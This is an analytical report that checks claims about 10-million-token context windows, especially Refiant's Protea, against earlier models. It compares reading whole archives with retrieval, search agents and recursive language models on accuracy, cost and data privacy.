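Meta released Llama 4 Scout, a model with a 10-million-token window, 15 months before Protea. Meta announced it in *The Llama 4 herd*, dated 5 April 2025, and made its weights available for download the same day. Scout is a mixture of experts with 109 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for any one token.

Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens, so the advertised window of 10 million is about 40 times as long as the longest training text. Most layers use rotary position embeddings, which encode position as angles. To help the model handle longer texts, Meta placed layers with no position signal in between. In those layers, the distance between two tokens does not affect their attention score, so even a distance of 10 million tokens produces no angles outside the range used in training.

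Scout also rescales attention scores while it runs, because a relevant token must outscore the others by a wider margin to keep the same weight in a longer text. If all the other tokens have equal scores, the margin needed for half the weight is about 12.5 at 256,000 tokens and 16.1 at 10 million. Multiplying all the scores by roughly 1.3 would make up the difference.

Meta tested Scout at its full length of 10 million tokens with a needle test and by measuring how well it predicts computer code. The code prediction test is weak evidence of long memory, because a model can usually guess the next piece of code from the lines just above it. Meta called the results compelling, but neither test measures whether Scout can reason over facts scattered through the text.

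Few people could have used the full window at launch. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, found that two hosting companies, Groq and Fireworks, capped Scout at 128,000 tokens and a third, Together, at 328,000. When Willison asked Scout to summarise a long online discussion, one service returned repetitive nonsense and another a usable but very short summary. Meta said it had heard of mixed quality and that hosts would need several days to set the models up properly.

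Willison found a hint about the caps in Meta's example code, which gives a limit of 1.4 million tokens on a server with eight H100s and 640 GB of memory. Scout's weights take about 218 GB at 16 bits each, which leaves at most 422 GB for the 1.4 million tokens. At that rate, 10 million tokens would need up to 3 terabytes, so a full window could take about five servers, which a large company could arrange but a university group might not be able to.

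Meta has not withdrawn the model. Meta's *Llama 4 models*, a page for developers, still advertises the 10-million-token window next to a download button.

### Qwen-Long

A less well-known Alibaba service challenges Refiant's claim more directly because it was a hosted product. Alibaba Cloud's *Long context (Qwen-Long)*, last updated on 25 December 2025, describes a model with a 10-million-token window, available to customers who hold an access key for the company's Beijing region. Customers upload files and then refer to them in a request. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen-long* puts the capacity at 15,000 pages, the same number Refiant gives for Protea.

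Alibaba's model might never process 10 million tokens at once. Text sent directly in a request is limited to one million tokens, and anything longer should be uploaded as files. Alibaba's software might search those files and pass only some of the text to the model, although Alibaba does call the 10-million-token figure a context window. Refiant's system might also search the text before its model reads it, since VoLo Earth's energy figures would fit that design too.

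### Models with no stated limit

Some developers claim their models have no context limit. In April 2026 Alchymia Labs, whose founder and team belong to the African diaspora, announced Regent, an open-source model in sizes from 3 billion to 50 billion parameters. In the announcement, which TechCabal published as *Alchymia Labs releases Regent, a production language model with no context limit*, the company also calls Regent the first production language model to come out of Africa. iFrame AI (2025) had earlier claimed in a press release to have the world's first model of its type with an "infinite context window".

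Regent is mostly a recurrent model, based on a design called Mamba-2, with ordinary attention in selected layers. A recurrent model can accept unlimited text, but its fixed-size state cannot keep all of it. "No context limit" therefore accurately describes how much text such a model can accept, but is a poor guide to how much it can recall.

Alchymia says that Regent's memory stays fixed however long the conversation gets, but Regent has attention layers, which normally need a cache that grows with the text. The claim can hold only if those layers look back over a limited stretch or discard old entries. Regent has a learned gate that skips attention for tokens that don't need it, which saves computation but doesn't by itself limit the cache. In its announcement, Alchymia gives no test score at any length. It also promises "millions of tokens" for its next flagship, which is odd given that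 it describes Regent's length as unlimited.

Recurrent models can accept input of any length, so if that counted as a context window, any of them would have a larger one than Protea. Comparing window sizes therefore makes sense only among models whose makers state a figure.

### Pokee-Isaac's zeros

Pokee-Isaac 28B, another model with a 10-million-token window, appeared in August 2026, a month too late to affect Refiant's claims. In Pokee's comparison, most rival models score zero at 10 million tokens, probably because the prompt exceeds their windows and Pokee counts every question as a failure.

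A zero of this kind reflects the size of the window, not how well the model reads. BEAM's developers avoided such zeros by giving each model the latest part of the conversation that fit in its window. A customer choosing between Pokee-Isaac and a leading model would learn more from their scores at one million tokens, where both can be tested.

### The windows of the leading models

TechCabal's launch report compared Protea with two better-known products, listing context windows of 500,000 tokens for Claude "on certain Enterprise offerings" and one million for Gemini on its higher-tier plans. The Gemini figure matches the window of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google had offered the same size to early testers of Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024.

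TechCabal's figure for Claude understated the limit available to developers. Anthropic had made the full million tokens available at ordinary prices months before Protea's launch, according to its announcement *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*. TechCabal's wording suggests that its figure came from subscription plans for the chat application, which can have lower limits than the developer service.

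By the higher figure for Claude's context window, Protea's largest window was 10 times the size of Claude's, not 20. The smallest Protea model's window was no larger than Claude's or Gemini's.

The gap had not closed by December 2026. Dotson puts the limit at one million tokens for even the largest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would include GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Subquadratic has an interest in making rivals' context windows look small, but a chart on its website gives the same figure for five cheaper models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini Hydrogen.

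### How far each claim holds

| System | Announced | Largest window claimed | Access when Protea launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic's LTM-2-mini | August 2024 | 100 million | Laboratory demonstration |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | Downloadable weights |
| Qwen-Long | By December 2025 | 10 million | Open hosted access, Beijing region |
| Regent | April 2026 | No stated limit | Downloadable weights, according to Alchymia |
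| SubQ | May 2026 | 12 million | Private test, with 12 million still a laboratory result |
| Protea | July 2026 | 10 million | Open hosted access, according to Refiant |

The description "one of the largest ever made publicly available" is true if Refiant's website accepts as much text as the company says. In July 2026, none of these systems with a stated limit offered the public a larger window, and Scout and Qwen-Long offered an equal one. Magic and Subquadratic had reported larger windows, but these were laboratory results and not publicly available.

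The claim to be first is much weaker. It is false if it covers any 10-million-token model that the public can obtain, because Meta released Scout in April 2025. It is also false if "production" means a hosted commercial service, because Alibaba Cloud had one at least six months before Refiant. Protea may still have been the first openly hosted model outside mainland China to take 10 million tokens in a single prompt. The hosts that Willison checked limited Scout to far fewer tokens, but one of them could have raised its limit in the following 15 months.

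Refiant's statement that competitors had only made promises is fair to Magic and Subquadratic but not to Meta and Alibaba. Naicker's milder claim, that long-context AI "hasn't really been commercially available", is also hard to defend, because Refiant counts its own one-million-token model as long-context AI and Anthropic was already selling a context window of that size at its ordinary rates.

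## Reading everything at once or searching for the relevant parts

A customer needs a 10-million-token window only if reading a whole archive gives better answers than searching it, or equally good answers with less trouble. In its press release, carried by The Green Sheet, Refiant calls the alternatives "elaborate workarounds" that feed data to a model in fragments. It says an engineering team could use Protea to load a whole codebase and "compress a month of analysis into a single day". An insurer could process years of claims in one pass, and other customers could load regulatory archives or decades of clinical trial data. TechCabal also mentions legal teams with hundreds of contracts to review.

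The alternatives to reading everything at once start by cutting the text into fragments. Software can then search the fragments for the relevant ones, let the model search them itself, or run the model on every fragment and combine the results.

### Similarity search

The standard method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which a program searches the archive and gives the model only the passages it finds. Take an insurer with 10 million tokens of claims files. The program cuts the files into, say, 20,000 chunks of 500 tokens. A small embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When a question q arrives, the program turns it into a vector too and scores every chunk c by the cosine of the angle between them:

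similarity = q·c ÷ (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

A retrieval system compares each chunk of text with the question, then pastes the 40 best matches, totalling 20,000 tokens, into the prompt along with the question. The calculation resembles attention, but it works on whole chunks instead of comparing every token with every other. A search for burst pipes can find a file that mentions only "water damage from a leaking boiler", which a keyword search would miss. Keyword search does better on claim numbers and surnames.

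Search is weakest on questions whose answers depend on linked facts. In the test proposed for Protea, a search for the town that order 4471 leaves from will probably find the document that names Karoo Freight. But the document about Karoo Freight's depot doesn't mention the order, so it may rank below hundreds of others about depots.

### Agents that search files

An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. It can solve the Karoo Freight problem with two searches, one for the order number and one for the company name found in the first.

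In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version. They store the long input as text files and let the model run ordinary commands such as grep, which lists every line containing a given word. The model can read the passage around a match, up to 8,000 characters at a time. In one example, the input is a Kalamang grammar, the kind of material Google used to demonstrate long context windows. The model searches about 19,000 lines for a word from the sentence it has to translate, then reads a 36-line passage around one of the matches.

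This method fails if the agent cannot guess which words the text uses. Belcak and colleagues give the agent a command that suggests variants of a search term, which helps with synonyms but less with facts that the text only implies.

### Recursive language models

A recursive language model can process every part of a text without putting all of it into one prompt. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives only a description of the input, such as its length and first few lines, and writes code to process the rest.

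Suppose the insurer asks how many customers reported a second leak within six months of a repair. The main model might print a few claims to check how the files are laid out, then write code that splits the archive by claim. The code calls a cheaper model to extract the customer, date and cause from each claim, and saves the results in a table. More code then matches the dates and counts the customers. Only a short extract of anything the code prints is added to the main model's context, so the context stays small. The loop ends when the code has stored a final answer.

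In the basic version, the cheaper model only answers. At greater "recursion depth", it can also write code and make its own calls. Results depend on how well the main model divides the task, and a badly written loop can make thousands of useless calls.

### Where a full reading does better

If the model receives the whole archive, no search program can leave out a passage it needs. Subquadratic makes this argument for its Savant model, saying that retrieval can lose information "before the model knows whether it needs it". Subquadratic sells long context windows, so its argument needs independent support. Skipping retrieval also makes the system simpler to build, because developers don't have to choose a chunk size or maintain an index.

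In *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and an industrial robot. With all three machines' manuals in the prompt, about 248,000 tokens, the models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly. With similarity search, which supplied about 8,400 tokens, they got 65.4%. In 52 cases only the full reading led to a correct answer, and in 27 only the search did, a difference too large to put down to chance.

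Reading the manuals in full suits safety questions. To explain why a robot took 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its limit was set to 200, the model has to connect the definition of the limit, the robot's stopping behaviour and how the controller interprets both. But Hamilton and colleagues compared full reading only with single-step searches, not with an agent that could search again, and the manuals they used would fill only a fortieth of Protea's largest window.

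*LongR* (2026) compares a model trained to consult evidence in a long prompt with simple retrieval and search agents. The model beat both on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, but the agents were weak. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, scored 28.4%, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

Google DeepMind built a broader comparison, a benchmark of 35 datasets with inputs of up to a million tokens. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LOFT*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro an entire collection of passages and compared it with systems designed for each task. For question answering, the rival system retrieved 40 passages and passed them to the same Gemini model. For database questions, Gemini translated the question into SQL, the standard database language, and a program ran the query. With collections of 128,000 tokens, the scores were as follows, where 1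 is perfect:

| Task | Whole collection in the prompt | Specialised system |
|---|---|---|
| Linking facts (HotpotQA) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Linking facts (MuSiQue) | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Finding several answers (QAMPARI) | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Finding several answers (QUEST) | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Average of all six question-answering sets | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Database questions | 0.38 | 0.65 |

Each set had at most 100 questions, so chance could explain some of the smaller gaps, but the pattern makes sense. Reading everything at once worked better when one passage led to another, while retrieval worked better when the system had to collect many separate items. Reading everything at once did far worse on database questions, where the model had to work out sums and averages without a program.

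At a million tokens, question-answering scores for reading the full text fell below those for retrieval. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and newer models handle long inputs much better, so the size of that drop is weak evidence about current models.

### Where searching does better

Long inputs tend to make models less accurate, and a search removes most of the irrelevant text before the model reads anything. To measure how much a model loses by never seeing the whole input, Belcak and colleagues compared their file-searching agent with a full reading on seven benchmarks, including LongBench v2, RULER and BABILong. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent scored 1 to 31 percentage points higher in every setting. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher.

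Opus 4.5's largest gains may partly reflect its 200,000-token window, since some inputs were longer than that. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts about a million tokens, so its gains are harder to explain this way. Belcak and colleagues also found that the amount of text the agent went through stayed roughly constant as the documents grew, which suggests that most of these questions depend on a small part of the input. They acknowledge that some tasks may still benefit from a long context.

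*SagaScale* (2026) reports that agents beat single-step retrieval on full-length novels with nearly all models. Accuracy fell as the books got longer for every method, including reading the full book, but it fell least for agents.

Zhang and colleagues tested inputs of Protea's size, using 150 research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. Each question came with 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. These always included the documents needed to answer the question, but the answer required combining several of them.

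| Method | Correct answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | Input did not fit |
| GPT-5 agent with keyword search | 51.0% | $0.71 |
| Reading in stages and summarising | 70.5% | $0.57 |
| Claude Code, with the text in files | 84.0% | $2.03 |
| GPT-5 writing code, no calls to other models | 88.0% | $0.44 |
| Recursive model, depth 1 | 91.3% | $0.99 |
| OpenCode with GPT-5, with the text in files | 94.0% | Not reported |

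Claude Code and OpenCode are programming agents that anyone can install. They weren't designed specifically for this task, but they answered most questions about a collection as big as Protea's largest window, using models that accept a few hundred thousand tokens at most. So the work Refiant advertises was already possible without a 10-million-token window. The table doesn't show whether reading the whole collection would have worked better, because no model in the test could accept that much input. Refiant could test this by running Protea on the inputs that fit in its window.

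There is a similar alternative for the codebase example. On questions about code repositories of up to 4.2 million tokens, GPT-5 alone got 24% right, partly because some repositories did not fit in its context window. The recursive version got 62%, and OpenCode, which searches files, got 64%.

Recursion helps most when nearly every line of the input matters. In the OOLONG-Pairs test, the model must list all pairs of entries that meet some condition, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the input length. The inputs were only 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's window, so a bigger window would not have helped. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, while the recursive version scored 58 at depth 1 and 76 at depth 3.

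Wang (2026) independently tried to reproduce the method in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, with mixed results, testing two Chinese open-weight models on 20 questions per condition. On a simple needle test, recursion lowered DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy from 100% to 85%, a difference of three questions, and raised the average time from 3.6 to 89.3 seconds. On the harder OOLONG test, in which the model must classify and count nearly every entry, DeepSeek's score rose from 0 to 42.1%, but Kimi K2's fell from 86.6% to 60%. DeepSeek's improvement is less impressive than it looks because, according to Wang's notes on an early run, the model had found the answers but scored zero for giving them in the wrong format.

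Searching also makes some errors easier to trace. A claims manager can read the 40 chunks behind an answer in about an hour, and an agent's log shows which words it searched for. A model that reads everything can cite page numbers, and the manager can check that those pages support the answer. But it is hard to check whether the model overlooked a contradictory letter on another page. Retrieval can miss that letter too, but the log shows whether the agent searched for it.

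### What the insurer would pay

Without a price for Protea, a cost comparison has to use other models. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* lists Savant's prices beside those of Claude Sonnet 5.5. In December 2026, Savant cost $0.10 per million input tokens and Sonnet cost $2.00. For cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored, Savant cost $0.01 per million tokens and Sonnet cost $0.10.

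For 100 questions about a 10-million-token archive, the input would cost:

| Approach | Input tokens charged | Savant | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reading for every question | 1 billion | $100 | $2,000 |
| One full reading, stored and reused | 10 million new, 990 million cached | $10.90 | $119 |
| Retrieving 20,000 tokens per question | 2 million | $0.20 | $4 |

Building the search index would add about 20 cents, at the embedding price that Hamilton and colleagues give for an OpenAI model. Answers of 1,000 tokens would add between a few cents and $10, depending on the model and how many parts it must process. Because of their smaller context windows, Savant would need to read the archive in three parts and Sonnet in ten, and someone would have to combine the partial answers. Protea's largest version would avoid that step.

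Retrieval costs a five-hundredth as much as repeated full readings, whatever the price per token, because it uses a five-hundredth of the text. Few insurers would worry about $10.90, but the difference starts to matter when many people use the system. At 10,000 questions a day, Savant would cost $1,000 a day with a stored reading and $20 with retrieval.

Storage fees can outweigh the savings from caching. Until the end of 2026, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash, or $0.075 if they are cached. Storing the cache costs another $0.50 per million tokens per hour, which would be $5 an hour for the insurer's archive. Each question answered from the cache saves $6.75, so caching pays off only if someone asks a question at least every 81 minutes or so. Over a week, storage alone would cost $840, more than the $750 for reading the archive afresh 100 times.

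Reuse also requires the text to stay the same. If a clerk corrects a claim near the start of the archive, the model has to reprocess everything from that point on, because the stored keys and values no longer match. A search index needs only one new chunk. New claims are less of a problem, since the insurer can add them at the end. The question must come after the archive, which is also the better place for it. When Lee and colleagues moved the question to the beginning, Gemini's average score dropped from 0.64 to 0.51.

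Hamilton and colleagues found that the full reading cost 26 times as much as similarity search, but their figures match the full input price. With cached text at a tenth of that price, the full reading would cost less than three times as much. For a collection the size of three manuals, that may be reasonable for eight more correct answers in every hundred.

At $0.99 per question, the recursive model would cost $99 for the insurer's 100 questions, almost the same as reading the whole archive with Savant every time. Zhang and colleagues estimated in 2025 that reading their inputs in full with GPT-5-mini, a cheap model, would cost $1.50 to $2.75. At Savant's price, it would cost $0.60 to $1.10. Cheaper reading of long inputs has therefore removed much of the recursive method's cost advantage, although its calls would also cost less with newer models.

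Delays have also fallen. Lee and colleagues waited about 100 seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro to answer a question about a million tokens, whereas Savant starts answering after about 10 seconds. Hamilton and colleagues' full readings and searches all took about five seconds on average, with no significant difference between them. At 10 million tokens, a new full reading would be noticeably slower than a single search, but perhaps no slower than an agent that searches a dozen times.

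### Which questions suit which method

A keyword search is enough to answer a question like "What did we pay on claim 88213?" Having the model read every document would take far more computation and could hardly improve the answer.

"Which customers found mould after we repaired a leak?" is harder to answer by search because hundreds of customers may match. If a typical claims file has 2,000 tokens, the archive holds 5,000 claims, and 20,000 retrieved tokens cover only ten of them. Similarity search would return ten good examples and leave out the rest without warning, while a recursive model can check every file.

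To answer "What was the average payout for storm damage in each province?", the insurer should extract the figures once and use a program to calculate the averages. At Savant's prices, reading all the claims would cost $1, and writing a 100-token record for each would cost another 25 cents. The insurer could then use a spreadsheet to answer any number of similar questions at no extra cost. The same records would help it find suspicious pairs of claims, such as those from two customers who share a bank account.

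The case for a single full reading is strongest when a question has no obvious search terms, such as "How have our assessors' reasons for rejecting claims changed?" The evidence could be anywhere, and no single letter contains the answer. But models also tend to do worse on such broad questions, as the summary questions in BEAM showed.

A full reading also makes sense for a small, stable collection that people consult all day, like the safety manuals. A one-million-token window is usually enough for that. Hamilton and colleagues suggest using retrieval by default and a full reading when the search seems uncertain or the question needs several sources. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) similarly reports that, in earlier studies, long context performs better when resources permit and retrieval costs less, though the findings conflict.

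Long windows can also improve search by making room for more results. Instead of 40 chunks, the insurer could give Savant the best 1,000, which would cost 5 cents per question and make it far less likely to miss something. Many customers would benefit more from using long context this way than from using it to replace search, which is the use Refiant presents.

### Where the data goes

In April 2026, Refiant was promoting models that customers could run on their own machines. It told TechCabal that banks, telecoms companies and government services could use AI without constant access to the cloud. TechCabal pointed out that Nigerian banks, which must now automate their money-laundering checks, could do so without sending sensitive data across borders. Ajayi likewise reported in *South African AI startup Refiant raises $5 million* that organisations could keep such data "closer to home".

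Protea is a hosted service, so customers have to send their archives to Refiant. The launch release does not specify where the company stores uploaded text, how long it keeps it, or whether it may train models on it. A customer would need to check the service's terms for these details before uploading anything confidential.

Those terms matter a great deal to the insurer because its claims files contain medical reports, bank details and home addresses. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act allows a company to send personal data abroad only under certain conditions, such as consent or adequate legal protection in the receiving country. The cheaper way of doing full readings also requires the provider to keep a processed copy of the archive between questions. Subquadratic invites business customers to ask about private deployments and "ZDR", or zero data retention, under which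 a provider does not keep customers' data.

Using retrieval with a hosted model exposes less of a company's data, since only the selected passages are sent out. A company can also keep everything in-house by running both the search and the model on its own hardware, which would suit the compressed models Refiant advertised in April. However, small models vary in how well they cope with short contexts. Belcak and colleagues ran five compressed open-weight models on a desktop machine with 128 GB of memory and limited each to 16,000 tokens at a time. On a test of fixing software bugs, Qwen 3.6 27B dropped only from 68.6% to 65%, but Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53% to 3.6%, mostly because its lengthy working left too little room to make progress.
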